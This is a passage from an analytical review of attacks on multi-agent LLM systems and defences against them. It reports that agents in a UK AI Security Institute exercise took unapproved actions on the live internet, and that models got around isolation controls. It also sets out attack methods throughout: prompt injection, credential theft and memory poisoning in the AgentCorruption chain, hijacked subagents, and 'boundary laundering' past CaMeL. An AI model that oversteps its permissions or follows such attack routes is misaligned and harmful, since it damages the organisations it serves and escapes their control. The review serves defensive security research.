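The way the researchers count successes adds to the problem. For each harmful action, they let every eligible agent play the attacker in turn, and they count the action as achieved in the headline rate if any agent succeeds. In a team of five, that usually gives the compromised agent four attempts from different positions, while an attack through text in the user's request has only one position. If attacks from each of the four positions succeeded 20% of the time and were independent, at least one would succeed 59% of the time.

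The headline rate may overstate even the worst case, because it lets the attacker use the Planner for one action and the Reviewer for another, depending on which worked. A real attacker can choose which agent to take over, but has to choose before seeing the result. Nöther and colleagues found that planning and managing agents made the most effective attackers, probably because other agents expect orders from them, while specialists such as the weather agent did worse. An attacker who always took over the most effective agent could therefore do well, but no better than the headline rate.

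Another choice makes the compromised agent look weaker. The benchmark leaves out trivial cases, such as a hostile Bank agent whose goal is to transfer money, but a real attacker would seek them out. If it included them and still counted a success from any position, the success rate for compromised agents could approach 100%.

The headline rates therefore measure how well one agent can manipulate others when it gets several attempts. They are less useful for estimating how much harm a company would suffer if an attacker took over one of its agents.

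### Separating the two advantages

To separate the effects of access and effort, an experiment needs four attackers: an outsider with fixed text, an outsider who adapts the text, a compromised agent that repeats a fixed message, and a compromised agent that adapts its messages. BAD-ACTS includes only the first and last. Other studies cover the other two, though on different systems.

*The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025) tests something close to a compromised agent that makes no attempt to persuade or deceive. One agent passes a harmful command to another that can run commands on the computer, without adding any argument, disguise or false context. Every model tested ran the command when a peer agent requested it. This suggests that access alone is useful to an attacker, at least when the receiving agent has the necessary tool and routinely follows its peers' instructions. Because the result is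 a count of models rather than attempts, it doesn't show how reliably the attack works on each model.

*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) tests outsiders who adapt their attacks. Paul and Nandy built a six-agent system that analyses financial documents. They wrote 50 attack texts for each of 14 routes into the system and revised the ones that failed in early rounds. An attack succeeded if it made an agent act outside its permitted role. They ran each attack on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and reported the highest success rate, so their figures describe the most vulnerable model.

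Text that arrived through tools succeeded 43% of the time, compared with 19% for text in the user's input. But in BAD-ACTS, text in the user's request succeeded more often than text in tool output on every model. How often each kind of injected text succeeds evidently depends on the system and on how carefully the text is written, so results from a single fixed sentence are a poor guide to what injected text can do.

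Paul and Nandy's attacker never fully controls an agent, but some of the attacks reach other agents through messages from an agent the attacker has already influenced. These attacks succeeded 31% of the time, less often than attacks in text from tools, such as documents and web services. The comparison is loose because the attacks targeted different agents.

### A benchmark with the opposite result

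Kavathekar and colleagues designed TAMAS to cover both kinds of attacker, and the results for the two look very different. The benchmark has 300 attack cases, ten for each of six attacks in each of five fields: news, education, finance, healthcare and law. Each field has a team of four agents. The researchers ran the cases on ten models, with the agents arranged in several ways. The table gives success rates averaged over the ten models for three arrangements built with the AutoGen software.

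| Attack | Orchestrator in charge | Fixed speaking order | Agents hand over to each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in the user's request | 82% | 79% | 68% |
| False claim of authority in the request | 78% | 80% | 82% |
| Text in tool output | 27% | 56% | 52% |
| One Byzantine agent | 44% | 47% | 47% |
| Two agents that contradict each other | 10% | 23% | 14% |
| Two colluding agents | 4% | 13% | 3% |

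In TAMAS, as in BAD-ACTS, text in the user's request usually works better than text in tool output. But text in the request also worked far better than any compromised agent, and two colluding agents did worse than one Byzantine agent. Taken at face value, the table would imply that attackers achieve less by controlling an agent than by influencing one, and that they become less effective when they work together.

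Success is measured differently for injections and colluding agents, which explains much of this. An injection succeeds when an agent calls the harmful tool the attacker wants. The colluding agents succeed only if both carry out their part. If we count cases where at least one did, their success rates rise to 22%, 34% and 22%, still far below those for text in the request.

A Byzantine agent counts as successful if it produces misleading output or the task fails, but tasks can fail without any attacker. On harmless tasks with an orchestrator, GPT-4o teams made 79% of the necessary tool calls and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite teams made 21%. Some of the Byzantine agent's successes may therefore be ordinary failures. Its successes are also harder to identify because a language model has to judge them. The judge's F1 score (a measure of accuracy) was 80% against human labels, compared with 100% for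 both kinds of injection.

For its injection attacks, TAMAS adds the harmful tool to the system along with the text. Someone who emails an invoice to a company can't give its agents a new tool, so the injection figures are for an attacker with more access than someone who can only send text.

With an orchestrator in charge, none of the ten models refused in any of the collusion cases, but the attacks still failed about 96% of the time because the agents went along with the plan without completing it. The low success rates therefore reflect how well these models carry out hostile instructions more than how dangerous collusion is.

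Kavathekar and colleagues also tested a compromised agent that could only try to persuade the other agents. It failed with every model, field and arrangement they tested, and they suggest that current agents may resist persuasion fairly well. BAD-ACTS contradicts this as a general claim, because its compromised agents also had to work through other agents and often succeeded. They could attack from several positions, and their instructions encouraged them to present the harmful action as part of the task. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, but neither paper tests which one does.

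### Equal effort for each attacker

ACIArena, by An and colleagues, comes closer to giving the attackers equal effort. It contains 1,356 test cases and 28 attacks on six widely used multi-agent systems. The attacks enter through an agent's inputs, its profile, or messages that the attacker alters in transit. The attacker tries to make the system do something else (hijacking), stop it from completing its task (disruption), or make it reveal secrets (exfiltration).

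The researchers used the same automated procedure to write the attack texts for all three routes:

1. Start with a handwritten statement of the attacker's goal.
2. Produce several variations of the text and run each one on several multi-agent systems.
3. Have a language model score each variation for harm and for stealth, meaning how closely it resembles normal text of its kind.
4. Keep the best variation and repeat until a fixed number of rounds has passed.

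When the attackers' effort was more nearly equal, neither did best overall. Malicious inputs had the highest success rate in most cases of hijacking and exfiltration, with malicious profiles slightly behind. Malicious profiles often did better at disruption, which An and colleagues attribute to the hostile agent being free to exploit its interactions with other agents. Altered messages could succeed almost every time at disruption but were ineffective at exfiltration.

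This pattern makes sense given what each goal requires. To hijack a system or steal a password, the attacker needs one specific thing to appear in the final answer, and a direct instruction may be enough to put it there. Disruption can happen in many ways, and an agent that works throughout the task has many opportunities to cause it. On the invoice desk, a single well-written sentence might redirect a payment, but a hostile Planner would be better placed to stop the whole desk from working.

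The results for malicious inputs do not contradict the containment argument, because each attack in ACIArena works through one designated agent. Where malicious profiles were less effective than malicious inputs, they were not the best possible use of control over an agent. A direct search for the most damaging responses, like the one by Wang and colleagues, might close or reverse the gap.

The stealth score may also have made the malicious profiles less effective, because it rewarded profiles that looked harmless. A hostile invoice benefits from looking normal, because the agent that reads it may otherwise become suspicious. But the other agents never see a compromised agent's profile, so its owner can write the hostile instructions as bluntly as the model will accept. The category of malicious inputs is also broad enough to include an agent's memory and its tool descriptions, which the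 sender of an email usually can't change.

The choice of system mattered at least as much as the route. With GPT-4o-mini, success rates for hijacking attacks on programming tasks ranged from 20% on CAMEL to 100% on MetaGPT and LLM Debate. CAMEL's rate may be low partly because it struggles to carry out instructions, whether they come from a user or an attacker. It solved only 14% of the programming tasks when no one was attacking it.

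### Newer models

All the models in BAD-ACTS, TAMAS and ACIArena date from 2025 or earlier. The low success rates in the public contest described earlier suggest that models have become better at ignoring injected text. If injected text now rarely works but agents still trust their teammates, the advantage of controlling an agent over injecting text may be larger than BAD-ACTS suggests. Checking this would require testing both kinds of attacker on the same new models.

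Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, offer the nearest thing. They tested GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 in the same team of ten agents, in which a planner divides up the task, other agents do research, analysis and programming, and several more check and combine the results. The researchers ran four attacks on 20 tasks, with three versions of each attack:

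| Attack | What counts as success | Success rate across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile text in retrieved documents | It passes through at least two agents unflagged | 61–72% |
| Fake plans and fake approvals from reviewers | The orchestrator accepts them without checking | 79–83% |
| False signals that the task is complete | The agents carry out less than half of the plan | 81–86% |
| A hostile process that takes an agent's place | Other agents accept and forward its output | 76–78% |

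Replacing an agent is the clearest case of control, and it succeeded more often than hostile text in documents, by 4 to 17 points. That gap resembles the modest advantage in BAD-ACTS more than the reversal in TAMAS. But the attackers' budgets differ, because some versions of the replacement attack take over two of the three agents working in parallel. The success conditions also differ. Hostile text can pass through two agents without ever causing a harmful action, which helps explain why the 61–72% success rate is so much higher than the rates in the contest.

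Bappy and colleagues also measured how much each attack reduced the team's accuracy, and the attacks rank differently by this measure. Without an attack, the team solved 80% of its tasks. Hostile text in documents reduced accuracy the most, even though that attack had the lowest success rate. Replacing an agent with a hostile process reduced it less, because the reviewing agents filtered out some of the false output. Bappy and colleagues call injected text the most effective attack, which fits the accuracy results but not the success rates.

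For a company, the damage usually matters more than whether one agent accepted another's message. A false account number does no harm if a later check catches it. This team seldom recovered once an attack had succeeded. After successful replacement attacks, its highest recovery rate was 22%, with Claude Sonnet 4.5. After successful text injection, it recovered less than 10% of the time on all three models.

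## How do attackers come to control agents in practice?

The experiments so far treat influencing an agent and controlling one as alternatives, but a real attacker can do one and then the other. Injected text makes a single agent do something small, such as give away its login, and the attacker uses the login to reach other agents. The chance that this ends in control is

P(control) = P(foothold) × P(escalation, given a foothold)

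A foothold is any hold on a first agent, however brief. Getting one depends on how well the language model resists hostile text and how often the attacker can try. Escalating from there depends mainly on ordinary computer permissions, such as what the first agent's login gives access to and which other agents act on its instructions. A model that resists hostile text better makes a foothold less likely, but an attacker who gets one may still be almost certain to escalate.

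### Two hundred attempts

In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran, 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model. Those were 2025 models, and their successors may resist attacks better. But for the most part, the contest counted an attack as successful only if the agent concealed it. An attacker who needs a few seconds to steal a login may not care about concealment, so the success rate for that purpose could be higher.

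An attacker who can email a company once can usually do so many times. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker who tries 200 times has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | After 10 attempts | After 200 attempts | Attempts for an even chance |
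|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 18% | 693 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 63% | 139 |
| 1% | 10% | 87% | 69 |
| 8.5% | 59% | nearly 100% | 8 |

Attempts are independent only if the attacker varies them. Suppose that one text in fifty works half the time on a certain model and the rest never work, so the average success rate is 1%. An attacker who sends 200 different texts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, but one who sends the same text 200 times has only a 2% chance, because that text probably never works.

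In the same example, an attacker can do much better by testing texts on a private copy of the agent until one works, and only then emailing the company. Anyone can rent the leading models to do this. Three emails with the tested text have an 87.5% chance of success, about the same as 200 untested ones. This approach is realistic because successful attacks often worked again on the same model in the contest's reruns. However, the private copy has to resemble the company's agent, including its system prompt and tools, which the attacker may have to guess.

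Repeated attempts also carry a risk for the attacker. Suppose the company notices each failed attempt with probability d and then shuts the attacker out for good. An attacker who keeps trying gets in before that happens with probability

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p at 1%, this probability is 50% if the company notices one failure in a hundred and 17% if it notices one in twenty. But the attacker may need only a new email address to start again. The attacker can also send one message to each of 200 companies. At 1% per attempt, the attacker gains two footholds on average, and each company sees at most one odd invoice.

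### From one chat message to every agent in the account

What a foothold is worth became clearer on October 8, 2026, when security researchers at Zenity Labs published a chain of attacks they call AgentCorruption. Cornelißen (2026), in *AgentCorruption*, describes it in detail. The target was Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a platform on which customers of AWS, Amazon's cloud business, run AI agents. Anyone who could chat with one public agent could go on to reach every AgentCore agent in the same customer's account and region (AWS divides its data centres into regions). The chain had four steps:

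1. Each agent runs in its own small virtual machine, where an internal service issues temporary credentials for the agent to use with AWS. The researchers built a simple agent with a tool for making web requests, then asked it in the chat to fetch its credentials and send them to a server of theirs. The agent did so. A tool for running commands worked just as well.
2. The credentials were also valid outside the platform, so the researchers used them from their own computer. From here on, no language model stood in the way that might have refused.
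3. What the credentials opened depended on the agent's role, which is a list of permissions. The default role covered all AgentCore resources in the region. With it the researchers could list every agent, download the agents' source code, call internal agents that the public was never meant to reach, read private conversations and collect stored keys for outside services.
4. The role also let them edit other agents' long-term memories. They planted entries telling an agent to fetch a page they controlled before every answer and follow the instructions there. Stolen credentials expire after some hours, but the planted entries stay.

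Cornelißen points out that only the first step is new, and that cloud engineers have known the rest for years. How far the attack goes depends on the role. If the owner gives each agent its own narrow role, the damage is limited to the agent that disclosed its credentials.

The attacker's budget, f, depends partly on the agents' permissions, though papers usually treat it as a fact about the attacker. Here the same attacker, with the same chat message, gains control of one agent under narrow roles and all of them under the default. Before planning for one compromised agent, the invoice desk's owner has to check that the permissions limit the attacker to one.

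It is less clear whether the researchers controlled the other agents in the strict sense. Their permissions let them read the other agents' software but not replace it, so they did not overwrite any system prompts. A model might also ignore a planted memory, since it is still text. The stolen keys gave them clearer control, because an outside service can't distinguish an attacker who holds an agent's key from the agent. For that service, the attacker has completely replaced the agent's outputs. The researchers could also call agents that had no connection to the public one, which amounts to adding links between agents, something the attacker in *MaMa* can't do. AgentCorruption therefore gives an attacker less power over each agent than *MaMa* assumes, but over many more agents and with new connections between them.

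The researchers demonstrated the chain on an agent they had built themselves, and they openly asked it for its credentials. Their result doesn't show how often a customer-service agent with a careful system prompt would hand over its credentials. Even if it rarely did, an attacker could succeed by trying many times. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports no known use of the chain by real attackers.

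Zenity Labs told AWS about the credentials on December 25, 2025, and about the broad role on January 12, 2026. In February AWS made the credentials harder to fetch by requiring a session token. In April it closed the first report as "informative". The role had not changed when Zenity Labs checked on June 22, but by September 29 it no longer allowed an agent to call other agents, read private conversations or access the secrets store. AWS does not accept that any of this was a vulnerability. According to Cornelißen, a spokesperson told two news sites that the research showed "expected and documented behavior".

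Amazon's description may well be accurate, but documented behaviour should worry a designer more than a bug the vendor would fix, because it stays in place until the customer reads the documentation and changes the settings. Unit 42, a security research group at Palo Alto Networks, also examined the default roles that AgentCore's starter toolkit creates and showed how an attacker can combine their permissions into a full attack chain.

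### What a child agent inherits

An attacker may not need stolen credentials to move from one agent to the next, because many agents create other agents. A personal assistant asked to plan a conference may start one subagent to look for venues and another to answer emails, and each needs instructions. *When Child Inherits* (Cai, Zhang and Hei, 2026) studies what a hijacked agent passes on to the agents it creates. It assumes that the attacker can only place text where an agent will read it, and that the attacker has already hijacked one agent this way.

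They worked mainly with OpenClaw, a widely used open-source personal agent, which creates subagents in two ways. A session-based subagent holds a continuing conversation. It starts with a copy of its parent's chat history and tool settings, and it can fall back on the parent's logins. A task-oriented subagent does one job from a prepared prompt and then ends. If m(a) is the parent's memory and m(b) the child's, a session-based child starts with

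m(b) = m(a)

so hostile text in the parent's memory is in the child's memory too. A task-oriented child gets the text only if it happens to be in the part of the memory that goes into the prompt.

To test this, Cai and colleagues told the main agent to read out a certain file whenever a message contained the word "popcorn". They then had it create a session-based subagent to tell jokes about history, and changed the file's contents. When they wrote "popcorn" to the subagent, it read out the new contents, although nobody had told it about the word or the file.

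The rule in this test was harmless, and the main agent received it openly from its own user. The test therefore shows that instructions pass from parent to child, but not that a child would follow a stranger's hostile text passed on the same way. The researchers also didn't measure how often inheritance leads to harm. They reproduced the flaws with models from five more companies, including GPT-5.2-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2, and conclude that the agent software causes them, so changing the model brings no meaningful improvement. That is convincing for the copying, which the software does regardless of the model, but whether a child obeys the copied text still depends on the model.

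Suppose a text has hijacked a parent with six session-based children and works on each child half the time, which is roughly the rate in the contest's reruns. On average it will hijack three of the children, and the chance that it hijacks at least one is 98%. By default, OpenClaw doesn't give subagents the tool that starts new sessions, so the children can't spread the text further by starting children of their own.

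Even if the owner finds the hostile text and deletes it from the parent, existing children keep their copies, and OpenClaw has no mechanism for instructing the children to delete them.

A hijacked child can also do more than its job requires. By default, OpenClaw gives subagents every tool except four that manage sessions. In one test, a subagent whose original prompt had nothing to do with running programs made a disguised file executable, ran it and set it to start whenever the user logged in. (The researchers had switched on command-line access, which is not part of the default set-up, though many owners would want it.)

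In another test, a subagent that reported Bitcoin prices followed an instruction to shut down a second subagent that tracked them, without approval from the parent agent. On the invoice desk, a hijacked helper might shut down the agent that checks payments against the list of known suppliers. Such shutdowns affect designs that assume a fixed limit on the number of faulty agents. The classical rule for exact agreement requires 3B + 1 machines to tolerate B faulty ones, so four machines can tolerate one. A stopped machine also counts as faulty. If one hostile agent out of four can switch off an honest one, B is two, and the rule would require seven agents.

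Agent Zero and Hermes, two other open-source systems, create only task-oriented subagents. These subagents inherit less from their parents, and the test with the Bitcoin agents has no equivalent in either system. Cai and colleagues attribute this more to missing features than to deliberate protection, which suggests that the advantage could disappear as developers add features.

### Routes that need no injection

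Some attackers don't need to fool a model, because they supply or own something the agents depend on. In July 2025, according to 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent*, a hacker added an instruction to Amazon's coding assistant Q that told the agent to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon then included it in a public release. The commands probably wouldn't have worked, and the hacker claimed to be exposing poor security. Still, the hostile text was part of the product rather than something the agent read later. An attacker with this kind of access decides the agent's instructions on every computer that installs the update, which makes f as large as the number of users.

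Skills pose the same problem on a smaller scale. A skill is a file of instructions for some kind of task, and people share skills through online marketplaces. Cai and colleagues note that a malicious skill goes directly into the agent's context and can corrupt every task-oriented subagent created for the role that uses it. Systems that limit what subagents inherit from their parent agents are still exposed.

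A tool server is a program, often run by another company, that offers tools to agents. Its owner decides what the tools return, so a malicious owner starts as an indirect attacker. Unlike an attacker who sends the agent emails, the owner has a permanent place in the system and doesn't need to get past a spam filter.

A company that connects a supplier's agent to its own system gives the supplier control of one agent from the first day. How useful that control is to an attacker depends on whether the other agents do what the supplier's agent asks. Unit 42's *When an Attacker Meets a Group of Agents* treats messages between agents as an additional way into applications built on Amazon Bedrock. The best available measurement is in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, where every model tested ran a harmful command when another agent requested it. Cai and colleagues add that this held even for models that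 resisted the identical text as a direct injection. A supplier's agent may therefore succeed with text that would fail in an email.

Attackers can also go through the cloud account. BeyondTrust's *AWS AgentCore Privilege Escalation* reports that a single permission is enough to read the credentials of any AgentCore agent's role, without any contact with the agent or its model. A dishonest employee or a thief with an employee's password might hold that permission. Mascellino's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (2026) reports flaws in Amazon's software kit for AgentCore that could let an attacker run commands in an agent's sandbox (the closed environment where it works) and reach AWS credentials from there. Both routes lead to the same kind of credentials that Zenity Labs obtained by asking, and both would stay open even if the model refused every hostile request.

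Finally, an attacker may take over the machine the agents run on. AgentCore can place several agents on one rented server, and AWS warns in its documentation that such agents are not isolated from each other and "must be mutually trusted". To isolate agents, it advises customers to run them in separate sessions, which puts them on separate servers. The warning describes a design, not an incident, but it means that designers should count the servers an attacker would need to take over, as well as the agents. If seven agents vote on each payment and run on two servers, one server holds at least four of them, so an attacker who takes over that server controls a majority.

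Sorting these cases by the kind of evidence behind them gives a fairly modest picture of real attacks:

| Route | What the attacker needs | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Chat, then stolen credentials | Access to one public agent | Demonstration on the researchers' own agent |
| Inheritance by subagents | Text in the parent's memory | Demonstration, without success rates |
| Hostile instructions in an official release | A way to change the developer's code | Real attack, with little risk of damage |
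| Agent from a supplier | A contract | Laboratory test of obedience between agents |
| Cloud permission or software flaw | An account, or unpatched software | Security research |
| Shared server | Control of one agent or of the machine | The vendor's own warning |

Only the attack on Amazon Q involved a real outsider, and it caused no known loss. The cases show that an attacker who influences an agent can go on to control it, and that this second step can be quick and reliable. They don't show how often criminals do this.

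### Agents that misbehave without an attacker

Some of the best-documented intrusions by AI agents had no attacker behind them. *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue* (Bhushan, 2026) describes a cybersecurity challenge that the UK AI Security Institute ran 122 times with several models. In ten runs (8%), agents took a total of 19 unapproved actions on the live internet. One tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and there was also a campaign to persuade a project maintainer to approve a change. The agents didn't have to escape their sandbox to do this. Bhushan says they could do more than they had the authority to do.

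The default role on AgentCore also had excess permissions, and OpenClaw gives a joke-telling agent a long list of tools it doesn't need. Excess permissions let an attacker turn a foothold into control. Even without an attacker, they allow an agent's bad judgement to cause an incident.

In other cases the agents did break through barriers. Bhushan cites an account OpenAI published on August 26, 2026, of research evaluations in which models got around isolation controls and gained access to other organisations' systems. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, said its own incident involved harvesting credentials and moving from one internal cluster of machines to another, which are the usual steps of a human intruder.

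The 8% in the UK challenge comes from an exercise in which the agents' task was to break into things. An agent that reads invoices has less reason to attack a software project, so 8% would be a poor estimate of how often such an agent misbehaves.

These cases strengthen one part of the argument for assuming compromise. An agent that misbehaves by itself already has the access that the attacker in *MaMa* needs, so the obvious objection about how much access that attacker needs doesn't apply.

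The cases provide much less evidence about the worst case. The agents in the UK challenge were presumably just trying to complete it. A thief who controls the Planner would wait for the largest invoice of the year and send false approvals that match the real ones in every detail. These reports contain no evidence that an agent would do that without an attacker. A company worried only about misbehaviour could reasonably rely on narrow permissions and good records, and leave the most cunning possible Planner out of its threat model.

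They also don't support the assumption that only a few agents are hostile, such as the single hostile agent in most of the *MaMa* experiments. If the Reader, the Planner and the agent that checks suppliers all run on the same model, they may all go along with skipping the check to get the bills paid sooner. The desk would then have no honest agent, even though nobody has attacked it.

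## Do defences against injected text work when an agent is compromised?

Most defences against injected text depend on the agent itself being uncompromised. Developers mark data so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, filter out suspicious text before the model reads it, or train the model to ignore instructions that arrive in data. These measures help an uncompromised Planner handle an invoice that contains injected instructions, but they do nothing to stop a Planner whose own instructions come from the attacker.

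Limits on tools and permissions depend on the software that enforces them, so they still hold when an agent is compromised. They may not prevent harm, though, because the agent can ask other agents to do what it can't do itself.

### Defences that need an honest agent

OpenAI and Anthropic both train their models to give some sources of instructions more authority than others. The *Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) gives authority to instructions from developers and users, but not to those in tool outputs or quoted text unless a higher-level instruction delegates it. *Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) directs a model to treat instructions in emails and search results as information rather than commands. This training should lead an honest Planner to ignore instructions in an invoice.

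The same rules help a compromised Planner. When one copy of Claude manages others, Anthropic wants the subagents to treat the manager as their operator or user, so the Payer should normally do what the Planner asks. Under OpenAI's rules, the Payer's system prompt can delegate authority to the Planner with an instruction to make the payments the Planner approves. Anthropic wants models to give operators less benefit of the doubt when their instructions could do more harm, but an instruction to pay a supplier looks like ordinary business.

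Training gives better protection against a compromised Reader. Under Anthropic's rules, a managing agent should treat its subagents' outputs as information, so the Reader shouldn't be able to give the Planner orders. But the Reader can still report a false account number, and ignoring the Reader's instructions doesn't protect the Planner from this because a false number isn't an instruction.

The source of a request matters in practice too. All 18 models in *The Dark Side of LLMs* obeyed another agent, although one had resisted a harmful command in the prompt and three had resisted a harmful command in a retrieved document.

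Marking data did little even against injected text. Nöther and colleagues put delimiters around data and told the agents to ignore any instructions inside them. The success rate of attacks through tool output fell from 21% to 19% in the travel workplace and from 10% to 8% in the software company, and stayed at 46% for the personal assistant. When the Planner is hostile, the delimiters don't cover the attacker's orders, because those are in the system prompt. The company could mark the Planner's messages to the Payer as data, but then the Payer would have no reason to act on genuine approvals either.

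Filters can be more useful. In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a team of agents in which a Researcher reads documents, a Validator reviews proposed actions and an Executor carries them out. They planted fake approvals in the documents. The Validator approved none of the unsafe tasks, but the fake approvals made it so cautious that it also blocked 49% of the legitimate ones. A filter that removed the fake approvals reduced this to 7%, although the Validator then approved 4% of the unsafe tasks.

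That filter cleans what the Validator reads, so it would have no effect on a hostile Validator. On the invoice desk, a filter in front of the Payer would at least receive the hostile Planner's approvals. But the Planner can word a false approval exactly like a genuine one, and only someone who knows the right account number could tell them apart.

### Limited tools and one hostile agent

Before redesigning any systems, Nöther and colleagues tested permission limits directly. They built a simple system for each of four workplaces and gave it two common safeguards. Least-privilege tool gating gives each agent only the tools its role requires, and a tool filter narrows these to the ones that suit the task. The attacker then made 25 attempts at rewriting one agent's instructions, learning from the most damaging attempts so far.

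The table shows average safety scores for the five worst of 25 runs, with and without an attacker. A score of five is the safest.

| Workplace | No attacker | One compromised agent |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 |
| Software | 4.65 | 3.20 |

On the travel scale, a score of two means a plan could cause serious but avoidable problems, and a score of one means it might do real harm. The attacks got the systems to send enormous sums of money, plan trips to areas with natural disasters, recommend a stock with a guaranteed return of 600%, and run code that deleted all the user's files.

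The comparison is fair because it uses the worst five runs in both conditions, but the scores reflect the strongest attacks the researchers found, and an average attack may have done much less. The experiment shows that limited tools and filters were not enough, but it didn't test these systems without those safeguards, which may still have prevented something worse.

The safeguards weren't enough because an agent without a tool can ask an agent that has it. The Planner on the invoice desk can't send money, but the Payer can, and the Payer acts on the Planner's approvals. If T(a) is the set of tools that agent a holds, the tools it can use directly or through others are

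reach(a) = T(a) ∪ reach(b) for every agent b that acts on a's requests

T(Planner) doesn't include the payment tool, but reach(Planner) does. reach(Planner) is an upper limit, since the Payer may refuse. A company that checks only each agent's own list of tools could easily conclude that its managing agents are harmless, even though they may have the greatest reach.

Nöther and colleagues also show how differently a defence can perform against the two attackers. Besides the systems with limited tools, they tested a defence with guardian agents, which intercept messages and tool calls and stop the run if they see something malicious. The attacker now had to bring about a specified harmful action, either by controlling an agent or by placing text in tool output. These are the success rates:

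| Workplace | Compromised agent, limited tools | Compromised agent, guardians | Injected text, limited tools | Injected text, guardians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 56% | 52% | 21% | 10% |
| Personal assistant | 39% | 31% | 46% | 30% |
| Financial articles | 9% | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Software | 47% | 45% | 10% | 9% |

In travel planning, the success rate of injected text was about half as high with guardians as with limited tools alone, but the compromised agent did almost as well as before. A company that tested its guardians only with injected text would have been far too optimistic. With the personal assistant, the guardians helped against both attackers. (Injected text could never succeed in the financial workplace, because the agents there call their tools only at the end of a run.)

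### Three protected agents, one hijacked system

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, defends against injected text by planning the agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted data. It splits the agent into two language models. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program specifying which tools to call and in what order. The quarantined model extracts information from untrusted material but has no tools. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program.

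If the Planner used CaMeL, the privileged model would take the employee's request to pay the week's bills and write a program that fetches each invoice, has the quarantined model extract the details, and sends the payment. An instruction in an invoice to email the supplier list to a stranger can't add that step, because the program is already written. The invoice can still influence choices the program allows for, so if the program pays urgent bills first, a thief can mark the invoice as urgent.

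A thief can also leave the program alone and change the account number. To deal with this, CaMeL tags every value with where it came from and who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policies. One policy might forbid payments to an account number that comes only from an email.

CaMeL was designed for a single agent. In October 2026, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), showed that a system can be hijacked even when CaMeL protects every agent in it. They built an orchestrator that manages two other agents, one that searches a database and one that sends notifications. A user asked for a summary of all job applicants to go to a colleague named Julie on Slack. In the database, the researchers had hidden an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The attack took four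 steps:

1. The database agent fetched the records. Its program was already fixed, so the hidden instruction had no effect.
2. The orchestrator received the records as data and had its quarantined model summarise them. Its program didn't change either.
3. The orchestrator put the summary into its message to the notification agent.
4. The notification agent treats messages from the orchestrator as requests from its user. Its privileged model therefore read the hidden instruction as part of a trusted request, and wrote a program that sent the Slack message and also the email.

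Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering" because untrusted text becomes trusted by passing from one agent to another. They ran the agents without any data policies, but a policy in the notification agent might not have caught the email, because the text loses its tags when it moves between agents.

They also prove that the problem exists in any hierarchy of two or more agents in which at least one tool returns untrusted data. If the agent with that tool manages another agent, some user request will make it call the tool and then put the result into an instruction to the other agent. If it has a manager instead, some request will make the manager ask it for the data and then send it a new instruction based on the answer. In both cases, untrusted data affects what an agent plans to do. The proof shows only that some requests are vulnerable, and protecting each agent separately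 still blocks many attacks. In all five trials, for example, it stopped an attack that relies on hijacking the database agent itself.

Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The receiving agent's privileged model receives the instruction but not the contents of the variables, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. In the example, the instruction would be to send the attached content to the named recipient, and the summary would be a variable. The tags now pass between agents with the variables, so policies can apply across the whole system.

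The tests covered five models, with 949 attacks on each. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. Most of the improvement came from two older models, GPT-4.1 (36.1% without CaMeL) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (24.6%). GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the benchmark can't show whether multi-CaMeL makes it safer. The 0.2% amounts to about nine successful attacks, all by boundary laundering. An attacker who wrote texts specifically for that route would probably succeed more often.

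CaMeL makes agents less useful because they can't change their plans after seeing the data. If an invoice turns out to be in Polish and the program has no translation step, the task may fail. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, protecting each agent with CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and multi-CaMeL by another 0.85.

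Peters-Gill and colleagues didn't test a compromised agent, but the design suggests that a hostile Reader could do only limited damage, while a hostile Planner would be much more dangerous. The Reader's answers reach the Planner as data, so it could report a false account number but couldn't add a payment to the program. If the attacker rewrites the instructions of the Planner's privileged model, that model writes the attacker's program, and the interpreter runs it. The thief's account number could then appear in the program itself rather than in an email, so it would count as trusted. The Payer would accept the request too, because in multi-CaMeL each agent still treats its manager as its user.

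### Four defences on fourteen routes

Paul and Nandy, whose attacker never fully controls an agent, tested a wider set of defences on their six-agent system. Across the 14 routes into it, the four defences together reduced the success rate from 31.2% to 4.2%. (The results they list for separate groups of routes imply an average of about 3.2%, which would be slightly better.)

The table shows what each defence achieved alone on the group of routes where it helped most. The last column gives what I think would happen if the invoice desk's Planner were compromised, based on my reading of the design.

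| Defence | Success rate before and after | With a compromised Planner |
|---|---|---|
| Signed messages | 31% to 2.8%, for messages between agents | The Planner signs its own false approval |
| Filters on everything agents send and receive | 43% to 9.5%, for text from tools | A false approval looks like a real one |
| Tools limited by role | 28% to 16%, for attacks on the orchestrator's coordination | The Planner can't pay, but can ask the Payer to |
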